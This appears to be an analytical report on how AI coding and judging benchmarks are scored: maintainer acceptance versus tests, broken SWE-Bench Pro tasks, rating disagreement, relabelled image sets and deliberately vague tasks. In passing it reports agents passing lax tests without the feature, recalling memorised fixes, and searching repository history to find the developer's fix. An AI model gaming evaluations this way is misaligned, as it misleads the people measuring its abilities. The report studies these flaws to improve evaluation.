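METR's earlier *Research Update* shows why the human patches matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood. They didn't review any human patches in the same way, so a reader can't tell how many of those would have met the same standard.

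### What the results say about progress

METR is confident about the gap but much less confident about the difference in yearly improvement. After adjustment, this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were state of the art when released, it shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. It also varies between projects. In scikit-learn, for example, acceptance improved faster than test scores.

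The fall from 15.5 to 9.6 points comes entirely from dividing by 0.68, which makes each yearly gain in acceptance 47% larger but doesn't change the gain in test scores. The division is appropriate if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, but it adds no new information about the trend.

A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, questions whether acceptance rose. Its author fitted several curves to METR's acceptance rates, testing each on points left out of the fit. A flat line had a smaller squared error than a steadily rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129). But there are only five models, and with so few points this kind of test tends to favour the simplest curve. One commenter objected that the models were not consistently their makers' flagships, which could hide a trend. Dividing by the human baseline can't settle whether acceptance rose, because it multiplies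 all five rates by the same number.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR appears to have calculated the second figure from the maintainers' raw decisions, without adjusting for how often they accepted human patches. If so, the 8 minutes partly reflects the maintainers' strictness. They accepted only 68% of human patches, so an agent needs 74% of the human acceptance rate to reach a raw success rate of 50%.

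The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table in R&D World (2026), so newer models fail very few of the tests. The study didn't measure how many of these newer models' patches maintainers would accept.

### Good patches that the tests rejected

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which assumed that maintainers would accept none of them. It checked this assumption with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks. Maintainers accepted a failed patch on only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%), and correcting for that rate barely changed METR's results.

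The check is weak because METR took the 31 patches from its pilot and a secondary check instead of drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The average model failed the tests on about 42% of tasks. If 3.7% of those failures were good enough to merge, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 22, and if 19% were, it would fall to about 12.

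Two findings suggest that the true rate of wrongly failed patches is above 3.7%. The maintainers who checked the patches also rejected about a third of the human ones, so they may have rejected some good AI patches that had failed the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading also allows for a much higher rate, since up to 44 of the roughly 130 tasks that an average top submission failed could have been solved correctly. That figure is an upper limit, and passing a loosened test is easier than satisfying a maintainer, but the two estimates are still far apart.

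### Whether good AI and human patches face the same odds

The human-baseline adjustment is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one.

METR's human sample can't test the second assumption because it contains only patches that projects had merged. If the maintainers wrongly accepted 10% of the bad AI patches that passed the tests, the average adjusted score would be about 29% instead of 33%, and the gap would be larger than METR reports.

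The first assumption matters more. The share of good AI patches that maintainers accept could differ from 68%. If it is 60%, a raw score of 34% becomes 57%, and if it is 76%, the score becomes 45%.

The maintainers may have known which patches were human. METR acknowledges that they could have recognised fixes already in their own projects, or spotted patterns typical of AI-written code. If this made them more lenient towards the human patches, the baseline is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low.

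The tasks may also differ. The human patches cover a random half of the tasks, while the good AI patches come from tasks that the models could solve, which are probably easier. Maintainers may accept simple fixes more readily. Good AI patches would then have a better than 68% chance of being accepted, and the adjustment would give the models too much credit. Comparing human and AI patches on the same tasks would reduce this problem but leave fewer patches to compare.

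Rejections for style are harder to deal with, because how to treat them depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Some AI patches fixed the bug but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR found that Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by turning test failures into patches rejected only for code quality. Such rejections are correct if the evaluator wants to know whether a project would merge the code. But if the aim is to measure whether the agent can fix bugs, maintainers are rejecting good work for a reason that probably affects AI patches more often than human ones, and the 68% baseline is too high.

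If the adjustment cancelled out strictness exactly, the adjusted score would be the same under a strict standard and a lenient one. METR's data allow a partial test of this, because METR also counted the patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of human patches met this more lenient standard. The raw gap between test scores and this measure was 23.8 points, which puts the AI average at about 34%, or 40% relative to the human patches, compared with an adjusted average of 33% under the stricter standard. With only 47 human patches, the difference may be noise, and METR describes the results under the two standards as very similar.

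Even when both assumptions hold, an adjusted score of 50% doesn't mean an agent is half as good as a human developer. Human developers usually revise their patches in response to feedback before a project merges them, whereas the agents had one attempt. METR says it is not comparing AI and humans under equal conditions. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

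The comparison also covers only one agent program and part of one benchmark. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they saw several patches for the same task. METR looked for signs that they became harsher or more lenient as they went along, and found none.

### How much 47 patches can establish

The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 patches, or about 32, and the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 55% to 81%. METR treats this baseline rate as exact in its published intervals. Allowing for the baseline's uncertainty gives the adjusted score of 50% a range of about 42% to 62%, even if the raw score of 34% is exact.

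Including the uncertainty in the baseline raises the standard error of the 24.2-point gap from 2.7 to roughly 4.3, but the main finding still holds, with an interval of about 16 to 33 points. For the gap to disappear, the true acceptance rate for human patches would have to be about 39%, well below the baseline's interval. Errors in the baseline matter even less for comparisons between models, because they change all the models' scores by the same proportion.

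A precise figure for a single model would require many more human patches, about 180 to get the 50% to within 5 points either way. The three projects have only 95 tasks in the benchmark, so reviewing the human fix for every one would still leave a margin of about 7 points.

These calculations treat the 47 verdicts as independent, although they came from four people. Other maintainers might have been stricter or more lenient. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, and some of that spread may be due to the reviewers rather than the agents. A separate baseline for each project would account for this, but if the 47 patches were split evenly, each baseline would use only about 16 and have a margin of error of about 23 points either way.

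### An impossible score on SWE-Bench Pro

This adjustment can't correct a score for faulty hidden tests. The developer's fix always passes them, so the human baseline is 100% and dividing by it changes nothing. Dividing by the share of sound tasks instead would make sense only if nobody could pass the rest.

OpenAI's audit judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, which leaves about 70%. The best score at the time was 80.3%, which R&D World lists for Claude Mythos 5. Dividing 80.3% by 0.70 gives 115%, above the maximum of 100%. *SWE-bench Pro*, a results page kept by the AI company Morph, lists a later, self-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which would become 128%.

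A score above 100% can make sense when it is relative to human work. If maintainers accepted 75% of an agent's patches and 68% of the human ones, the ratio would be 110%, meaning that they accepted the agent's work more often. But the SWE-Bench Pro calculation is supposed to give the share of sound tasks that the model solved, which can't exceed 100%.

To see what went wrong, let $s$ be the share of sound tasks, $c$ the model's pass rate on them, and $f$ its pass rate on the broken ones. Its score is

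$$p=sc+(1-s)f,$$

and dividing by $s$ gives

$$\frac{p}{s}=c+\frac{1-s}{s}f.$$

The result equals $c$ only if the model fails every broken task. If 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 34% of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. If it passed all the broken ones, it solved only 72% of the sound ones. The total score doesn't determine where the model falls between these two cases.

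Models pass broken tasks partly because OpenAI counts tasks with lax tests as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an audit of 100 random tasks, reports that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task is to let invited people register without an email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without adding the feature.

Lax tests are only part of the explanation. If we count as unpassable only the broken tasks whose main fault was something other than lax tests, 77% of the benchmark remains according to OpenAI's agent-assisted review, and 75% according to its engineers. The adjusted scores are then still 105% and 107%, respectively. Even if the model passed every remaining task, it must also have passed at least 26 of the supposedly unpassable ones by the first count, or 36 by the second.

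Models can pass such tasks by guessing well or, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified, by remembering details of the fix. Some agents may also have been able to look up the answer. Morph describes a bug report, since closed, about a popular agent program that let agents search a project's full history and find the developer's fix. The person who filed it found that this happened in 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. That doesn't show that the same thing affected the 80.3%.

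Dividing a score by the share of sound tasks can also give a wrong result that is still below 100%. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified averaged 74%, and Aggarwal and Hu's models left 77% of the tasks unflagged. Dividing 74% by 77% gives about 96%, which looks plausible for strong agents, but the submissions actually averaged 88% on the unflagged tasks.

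## Scoring tasks that have several acceptable answers

The Rogan-Gladen estimator requires the grader's error rates, which can be measured only if there is a right answer. An open question has no single right answer, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for scoring the acceptable ones. Several rules are defensible, and they can produce different rankings of the same systems.

An invented example is enough to compare ways of scoring these tasks. An agent has summarised a long contract accurately but left out some minor clauses. An overseer can accept the summary, send it back for revision or reject it. Of ten experts who also review it, six accept it, three send it back and one rejects it. Evaluators usually take the most common choice as the reference answer, so an overseer that sends the summary back gets no credit.

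### From acceptable answers to votes

Guerdan and colleagues model how raters produce votes like these in three steps. Each rater starts with a stable response set, the answers they would consistently call reasonable after careful thought. For example, seven of the ten experts might find it reasonable either to accept the summary or to send it back. Of the other three, one would only accept it, one would only send it back and one would only reject it.

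The second step is rater error. A rater in a hurry may overlook a reasonable answer or tick an unreasonable one. If one of the seven experts overlooks "revise", a form that asked for every reasonable answer would record two experts for "accept" only, one for "revise" only, six for either and one for "reject" only.

The third step is the forced choice. The usual form allows only one answer, so the six experts who find two verdicts reasonable have to pick one. If four pick "accept" and two pick "revise", the totals are six for "accept", three for "revise" and one for the third verdict.

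Guerdan and colleagues write the whole process as

$$O=F(E\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters with each stable response set, and $O$ gives the share of votes for each answer. The matrix $E$ holds the probabilities of recording each set given the stable one, and $F$ holds the probabilities of picking each answer given the recorded set. With the sets in the order "accept" only, "revise" only, either, and "reject" only, the example runs

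$$(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.7,\,0.1)\;\rightarrow\;(0.2,\,0.1,\,0.6,\,0.1)\;\rightarrow\;(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1).$$

Ten experts who each found only one verdict reasonable could have produced the same votes. Seven of them would then object to sending the summary back, whereas only two object in the example. An evaluator can't distinguish between these two situations from the votes alone.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make errors, their votes determine which sets of answers they find reasonable only if the form has an option for each possible set. A yes-or-no form needs one more option, such as "both are reasonable". But three verdicts allow seven sets and five allow 31, so forms with three or more verdicts would have to let raters tick several answers.

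The model assumes that all raters make errors at the same rates and choose between acceptable answers in the same way on a given item. Real experts probably differ in both respects, but that would not make their votes any easier to interpret.

### Judges chosen by agreement with the majority

Forcing raters to choose one answer distorts measured agreement most when people and models choose differently between answers they consider reasonable. Suppose people usually accept a piece of work when either verdict seems reasonable, while a model usually rejects it. They will appear to disagree on many items where each would have found the other's answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues cite survey research in which people and language models differed in this way.

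They tested the effect in simulations where they knew every response set. They chose a judge using various measures of agreement, then checked whether it made the same decisions as the simulated people. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions, agreement with the most common vote was a poor way to pick the best judge. Rater error mattered less, even when raters recorded the wrong set 30% of the time, because it affects every judge's score and so often doesn't change their ranking.

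The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by ordinary forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. The researchers simulated the human response sets instead of collecting them, so the 31% figure depends partly on their assumptions.

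An earlier version of the paper shows how much the assumptions can matter. It used a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the possible ratings combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Some raters in that category might have found "toxic" reasonable too, but the data don't show how many, so Guerdan and colleagues tried shares from 0 to 40%. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters would have found "toxic" reasonable. They then measured how often each of five models made the same decision. Two of the models did best under different assumptions:

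| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same decision as people | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small, same decision as people | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

Selecting by agreement with the majority vote gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every column, because the votes are the same in each. At an assumed share of 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about a third worse than Mistral Small.

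But Mistral Small's results are what we would expect from a model that calls every comment toxic. As the assumed share rises, more comments count as toxic until all of them do, and such a model is then always right. If Mistral Small did this, it ranked best in the last two columns without distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones.

Response sets don't guarantee a good choice of judge either. At an assumed share of 0%, the judge with the smallest squared error on the response sets is also Mistral Small, which made the same decision as people on 6% of comments, while another judge did so on 61%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that two measures can rank judges in different orders unless one always rises with the other. Evaluators choosing a judge for a particular decision should therefore measure how well each candidate makes that decision.

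### Four rules for the contract summary

Evaluators can credit any acceptable verdict, give credit in proportion to expert support, compare whole distributions of verdicts, or report results separately by level of agreement. The first two give the following credit for each verdict on the contract summary, based on the answers the experts recorded:

| Rule | Accept | Revise | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
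| Match the most common vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match any verdict that at least half the experts find reasonable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit equal to the share of votes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Credit equal to the share who find the verdict reasonable | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When any acceptable verdict earns credit, scores depend on what share of experts must find a verdict reasonable for it to count as acceptable. With a threshold of 80%, "revise" no longer earns credit, while with a threshold of 10%, every verdict earns credit and the item no longer tests anything.

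Proportional credit, which scores each verdict by its share of the expert votes, avoids a threshold but limits the maximum score. The experts split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on this item, so no overseer can score above 0.6, and a low average across items may mean that the experts disagreed a lot. An overseer scores highest by always giving the most popular verdict. One whose verdicts varied in the same proportions as the experts' would average only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

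That second overseer scores better if the evaluator compares distributions. The evaluator runs the overseer many times, or asks it to predict the votes, and measures how far its distribution is from the experts'. If the overseer accepts the summary half the time and sends it back half the time, its shares differ from the experts' by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Half the sum of these differences, called the total variation distance, is 0.2. An overseer that always accepts the summary has a distance of 0.4, although it gets full marks under the usual rule.

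Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k},$$

which changes when $P$ and $Q$ swap places. With the experts as $P$, the overseer that splits its verdicts evenly gets an infinite penalty because it never rejects the summary and one expert did. With the overseer as $P$, the divergence is only 0.16. In the toxicity study, at an assumed share of 0%, one direction picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picked Mistral Small.

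Reporting scores by level of agreement does not change the grade on any individual item. The contract summary goes into a group of items with a six-out-of-ten majority. An overseer that sends it back is still marked wrong, but this does not affect the overseer's score on the unanimous items.

### Partial credit for medical images

Medicine has good data for testing these rules because several experts often label the same image. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, point out that a majority vote gives the same label to an image that six of ten experts call positive and one that all ten call positive. They applied proportional credit to two standard measures, including AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one.

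In their version, an image that 60% of experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. With the images in descending order of the model's scores,

$$\text{soft AUROC}=\frac{1}{n^+n^-}\sum_i\sum_{j<i}(1-p_i)\,p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of experts who call image $i$ positive, $n^+$ is the sum of these shares and $n^-$ is the sum of $1-p_i$.

If three images have expert support of 100%, 60% and 0%, a majority vote labels the first two positive and the third negative. A model that ranks them in that order gets an ordinary AUROC of 1, and so does a model that swaps the first two. The first model's soft score is 0.89 and the second's is 0.71, because the soft score is higher when the image with unanimous support ranks above the contested one. The first model's order is the best possible, so 0.89 is the maximum soft score for these images.

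Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks, three from skin images and six from chest X-rays. Soft scoring lowered the scores, brought them closer together and often changed which network ranked first. VGG-16, an old network, came first on several tasks. On one task, detecting a collapsed lung, the ordinary AUROC explained less than half of the variation in the soft AUROC ($R^2=0.465$). That figure comes from only four networks, so it could easily have been quite different with another four.

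When Lionetti and colleagues rescored models from a public X-ray leaderboard, the order also often changed, including at the top. In a comparison of methods for finding wrong labels in medical images, one method fell from second place to near the bottom, while the best method stayed first.

Soft rankings were also more stable, on average across 13 tasks, when the researchers resampled the annotations. This helps anyone choosing between models, but a stable ranking can still be based on the wrong criterion. Lionetti and colleagues say the clinical consequences still need study.

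### X-rays grouped by expert agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend reporting results by level of expert agreement, especially when experts score poorly. In their model, if a share $p$ of experts gives the majority answer on an item, another expert with similar training gives it with probability $p$. On items where 60% of experts agree, that expert's expected accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The expert's chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 such items right is about 1 in 60,000.

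They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had marked each one for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the majority supplied the reference answer. Three other radiologists who read the same X-rays matched the reference answer 95% of the time on average when the first five agreed almost completely, and 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%, when the five split three to two.

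The gap between radiologists and AI models also depended on the level of agreement about a case. When judging whether an X-ray showed a medical device, the radiologists had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 on the clearest cases, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 22 points behind. On cases with a three-to-two split, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. An evaluator who looked only at the split cases might conclude that the models had caught up.

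A single score for the whole dataset can have the same effect. Elangovan and colleagues note that earlier studies reported expert-level performance on this dataset because a model scored an F1 of 0.60 and radiologists scored 0.62. They also cite a dermatology study by Stutz and colleagues, which found that ignoring uncertainty in the reference answers made a model's performance look better than it was.

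F1 is poor for comparing the groups because it depends on how common a finding is. According to Elangovan and colleagues' formula, a rater who matches the majority 90% of the time should have an F1 of 0.90 if half the X-rays are positive, but 0.15 if 1% are. Accuracy doesn't depend on how common the finding is in their model. If clear cases of a finding are rarer than contested ones, the clear group can have a lower F1 even though the raters are right more often.

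Five raters also give only a rough estimate of agreement. If 80% of all radiologists would give the same answer on an X-ray, five chosen at random will split three to two about a quarter of the time. The contested group therefore contains some fairly clear cases. It also contains findings that have a right answer, since a patient's lung either has collapsed or hasn't, even if the X-ray doesn't show which.

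Evaluators need to report every group, because reporting only the high-agreement group filters out the contested items and brings back the selection bias.

### Two ways to rescore ImageNet-Hard

Guo's comparison of two scoring rules on ImageNet-Hard shows that accepting more answers has a large effect on scores if wrong answers keep their credit. ImageNet has one label per photograph, but many photographs show several objects that ImageNet has labels for, any of which could be a reasonable answer. For the ReImageNet project, annotators marked every noticeable object. Guo used these annotations to rescore 103 models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard.

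His lenient rule added the classes that the annotators had found and kept the original label. His strict rule accepted only the classes they had found and dropped photographs that showed no ImageNet class. The best model scored:

| Rule | Photographs | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | All with a decided annotation | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict | The 87% with a valid class | 64.3% | 65.3% |

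The original scores differ because the strict rule covers fewer photographs. On those photographs, accepting the new classes turned 26% of the model's errors into correct answers, which raised its score by about 9 points. But 13% of its original successes had matched a label for something that wasn't in the photograph, and no longer counting those as correct lowered the score by about 8 points. The lenient rule makes only the first change, so nearly all of its gain disappears when answers that match wrong labels stop receiving credit.

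The totals also imply that the model gave the original label on about half of the photographs that show no ImageNet class. It may have learned the original labellers' mistakes, although the new annotators could be wrong about some of these photographs.

Rankings changed less than the lenient scores. Guo compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Under strict scoring, $\tau$ was 0.93, so about 3.5% of all pairs of models swapped places. On a sample of the whole benchmark, where two language models supplied the extra answers and the original labels were kept, $\tau$ was 0.90, so about 5% of pairs swapped. Most of the 103 models probably differ too much in ability to swap, so these figures are of little use for judging how often close competitors do. In the top ten, strict scoring moved some models by up to two places.

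Corrections can change a conclusion even if they barely change the ranking. Researchers sometimes ask whether a type of model does better on hard images than its ordinary ImageNet score predicts. For 22 models trained on images with text, Guo's corrections changed the result from 3.7 points worse than predicted to 2.1 points better. Much of that correction came from language models. On the half with human corrections, the models still did worse than predicted, though the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

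### Wide sets, blind spots and cost

Crediting any acceptable answer makes the test easier to pass. A random verdict on the contract summary has a two-in-three chance of getting credit, and the same rule raised the overseer's score in the earlier 100-task example from 84% to 86%. Evaluators should at least report what a random overseer would score under this rule.

The acceptable set can also grow just because more people contribute to it. If each rater has a 5% chance of endorsing a bad answer by mistake, and one endorsement is enough, the bad answer gets into the set 14% of the time with three raters and 40% of the time with ten. Requiring half the raters to agree excludes most of these bad answers, but also excludes sound readings that only a minority would think of.

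A harder problem is that all the raters may miss the same acceptable answer. ReaL, an earlier relabelling of ImageNet, asked people to approve or reject classes that a group of models had proposed, so an object that no model proposed could not become an acceptable answer. ReImageNet's annotators labelled the photographs from scratch. Guo found that for only 86% of photographs do the two projects agree on whether the original label is right.

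Using models to find the missing answers can make evaluators too confident in the labels. Guo had two language models check a sample from ImageNet-A, another collection of difficult images. A human annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 photographs, but the two models jointly flagged only about one of the 14. Correcting the scores with the models' answers changed them little, so an evaluator might have concluded that the labels were fine.

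Larger sets of answers don't necessarily solve this. VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, has ten human answers per question, and under its official rule a model fails a question only if fewer than three people gave the model's answer. Guo tested six models on a sample of questions and called a question disputed if fewer than half the annotators gave the most common answer. Of the questions that all six models failed, 77% were disputed, compared with 19% overall. Some of these questions must be difficult, but the ten annotators may have missed reasonable answers to others.

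Collecting response sets takes more work than collecting votes, because raters have to consider every option, but better data may make up for some of that work. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item were as good as those chosen using three, as long as the form had an option for every response set.

An evaluator who already has votes could also collect both a vote and a response set on a small random sample. This would show how often people who vote for one answer would accept another, a rate that Guerdan and colleagues had to assume for the toxicity data. The evaluator could then apply that rate to the remaining votes, as long as it is similar across items.

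### Long agent tasks

All of these rules start from a short list of possible answers. When an agent builds an application, nobody can list the acceptable results in advance, because the agent makes many design choices, and just 20 independent yes-or-no choices lead to more than a million possible results.

Experts can still judge the finished work, using a short list of verdicts such as accept, revise and reject. An agent would get full credit if at least half of the experts found "accept" reasonable, or partial credit equal to the share who did. The experts would have to review every new agent's work, which would take 300 hours per agent with 100 tasks, three experts per task and an hour for each review. Scoring overseers this way takes much less expert time, because evaluators can collect response sets once for a fixed collection of finished work and use them for every overseer.

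Evaluators could list requirements instead of results, marking each possible feature of the work as required, optional or forbidden, so that they can score agents without a new expert review each time. This would have helped in *AgentJudgeBench*, where agents lost credit for calling reasonable extra tools that were missing from the reference list. But choices that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. A report can use British or American spelling, for instance, but shouldn't mix them. The requirements have to cover such combinations, and experts still need to look at failures in case an agent found a good approach that nobody anticipated.

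Comparing distributions makes less sense for agents than for overseers. A user who asks for an application wants one that works, and gains nothing if the agent's designs vary in the same proportions as those of human developers.

If evaluators report scores by level of expert agreement, and measure that agreement on each agent's own results, each agent gets a different set of tasks in each group. A good agent may turn a vague request into something every expert accepts, which moves the task into the high-agreement group for that agent alone. To keep the groups the same for every agent, evaluators would have to form them before seeing the agents' work, for example from experts' disagreements about the task description or about a shared set of sample results.

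## Rewriting the task or letting the agent ask

An evaluator can write the missing details into an ambiguous task's description or give the agent someone to ask. Both approaches keep tasks that filtering would discard, and neither requires an estimate of the grader's error rates. But unlike filtering and correction, they change what the agent has to do, and therefore what its score measures.

### Adding the missing requirements

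SWE-Bench Pro added requirements to every issue, but OpenAI still judged about 30% of its tasks broken. One difficulty is that whoever writes the requirements has to notice what is missing from the issue.

BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics data-analysis tasks, shows the same difficulty. Experts reviewed 50 of the tasks again after publication and revised 17, changing the question, the reference answer or both. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split these revisions into 24 separate faults. They then had five language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution and grading, and at least one model identified 20 of the 24.

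The problem the models flagged most often was missing instructions. One task asks for the correlation between the length of genes and how strongly they are expressed. The reference program first filters the genes by expression, a step that isn't in the question. Another task compares gene activity in a disease group and a control group, and the reference program adjusts for sex, which isn't in the question either. A competent analyst could reasonably include or skip these steps, so an agent can lose credit for a sound analysis. Adding a sentence to the question to specify the step would make the grading fair, but it would also make the decision for the agent, and deciding what to adjust for is a large part of an analyst's job.

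The experts' revisions were uneven. They told agents to report one difference as a decimal, although the grader also accepted a percentage. In another task, the reference program drops two samples that are not mentioned in the question. All five models identified this omission, but the experts had not flagged it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author knew why the samples should be dropped. SWE-bench's annotators, who had read the fix, may have overlooked missing details for the same reason.

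### The git clone

In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor argues that adding every missing requirement makes a benchmark less useful. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of git, the version-control program, and had another AI tool write some simple tests. The clone passed them, but he found four problems on closer inspection. Two were violations of explicit instructions, so further tests could fairly catch them. One was a defensible design choice. The last was that the program could commit and modify files outside the repository, which the instructions didn't forbid.

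As an auditor, he would call a test for this last problem overly strict. Adding the rule to the instructions would make the test fair, but the agent would no longer have to think of it. If evaluators spelled out every side effect and edge case, he argues, the task would measure only how well an agent follows instructions and writes code. An agent that replaces a developer has to think of such details itself. He therefore recommends that instructions omit requirements that would be obvious to a human developer. A few runs of the newer GPT-5.2-Codex did better on average, but 75% of them still allowed files to escape the repository.

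Hidden requirements are a problem because an agent can fail after making a choice that its user would have accepted. Descriptions can still have some gaps. OpenAI's reviewers accepted those that a sensible reading or the surrounding code could fill. By that standard, a description can leave out a function name that follows from a convention used throughout the code, but not the wording of scikit-learn's deprecation warning, which can't be worked out from the issue or the code.

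Both sides therefore accept some unstated requirements but disagree about which ones a competent developer would work out. The git clone is a hard case because a new project has no surrounding code to consult. Real git refuses to add files from outside the repository, which is a reason to expect the same of a clone. But one reader of the post replied that a reasonable developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially if they didn't know what the program was for.

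An evaluator could settle this by giving the description to several developers and counting how many prevent the escape without a reminder. Models are a poor substitute for developers because, if most models behaved like GPT-5.2-Codex, the majority rule in *TESTJACK* would excuse the oversight that jonathanpgabor wants to measure.

The same reader expected agents to do much better if told that the code was for a valuable company's production system. An evaluator could therefore write a milder revision that states what the program is for but leaves the agent to work out what that requires. A test for escaping files would then be easier to defend.

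### Two versions of the same task

An evaluator can also keep both versions of a task, one fully specified and one with information removed, as paired variants that share the same environment and grading. Since the variants differ only in the information they give, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the missing information.

Such pairs supply part of what the selection-bias formula, $w(c-a)$, needs: the gap between the score on clear tasks, $c$, and the score on ambiguous ones, $a$. Let $a^*$ be the score that the system would get on the ambiguous tasks if someone clarified them. Then

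$$c-a=(c-a^*)+(a^*-a).$$

The first part is the difference in difficulty that would remain after the tasks were clarified. It could be large in SWE-bench, where OpenAI's screening removed long tasks more often than short ones. The second part is the effect of vagueness itself, which pairs measure.

Suppose that 30% of tasks are ambiguous, and that an agent scores 80% on the clear tasks, 40% on the ambiguous tasks as users wrote them, and 70% on the ambiguous tasks after they are rewritten. Its overall score on the tasks as users wrote them is 68%. Removing the ambiguous tasks raises the score to 80%, and rewriting them raises it to 77%. These scores are 12 and 9 points too high as estimates of how well the agent handles tasks as users write them.

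### Making a clear task vague

Ordinary ambiguous tasks have no complete version to compare them with, so researchers usually start with clear tasks and remove information, using quite different methods.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out so much that a coding agent shouldn't be able to solve an issue from its summary alone. On average, the summaries kept only 8.5% of an issue's named entities. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full issue and could reply that it didn't have the information.

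*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with tasks that agents could already do at least partly, taken from three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. A language model split each description into pieces, each giving part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It then estimated how badly the task would suffer without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the result several times. They classed the missing detail as critical if agents always failed, harmless if they always succeeded, and in a middle category if results were mixed. They also discarded deletions that left a different but valid task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34".

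In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) made data-science tasks ambiguous. In 51 tasks, the agent had to predict one column of a table from the others. They renamed that column and added a decoy that had the same distribution of values and could be predicted about as well from the other columns. They then asked the agent to predict the "value". In another 61 tasks, they left the data alone but removed the measure that would be used to score the predictions. People and language models checked that each altered version had several plausible readings, that the choice between them mattered, and that the rest of the task was unchanged.

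*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six vague versions of each of 48 tasks. Each version makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft these versions, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers then ran every version, including the originals, three times with each of 20 combinations of a model and a harness (the program that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

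### How far scores fell

Scores fell in all four studies, but by very different amounts. The figures below can't be compared across studies. Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, Stoisser and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, and Huang and colleagues report the share of runs that finish the task without breaking its constraints.

| Study and missing information | System | Full version | Vague version | Vague version with questions |
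|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, details of tool-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues, details of SWE-Bench Pro tasks | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, details of SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Stoisser and colleagues, which column to predict | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Stoisser and colleagues, how predictions are scored | GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
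| Huang and colleagues, goal | Average of 20 | 76.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) |
| Huang and colleagues, context | Average of 20 | 76.5% | 19.4% | 29.1% (estimate) |
| Huang and colleagues, constraints | Average of 20 | 76.5% | 0% | 3.2% (estimate) |

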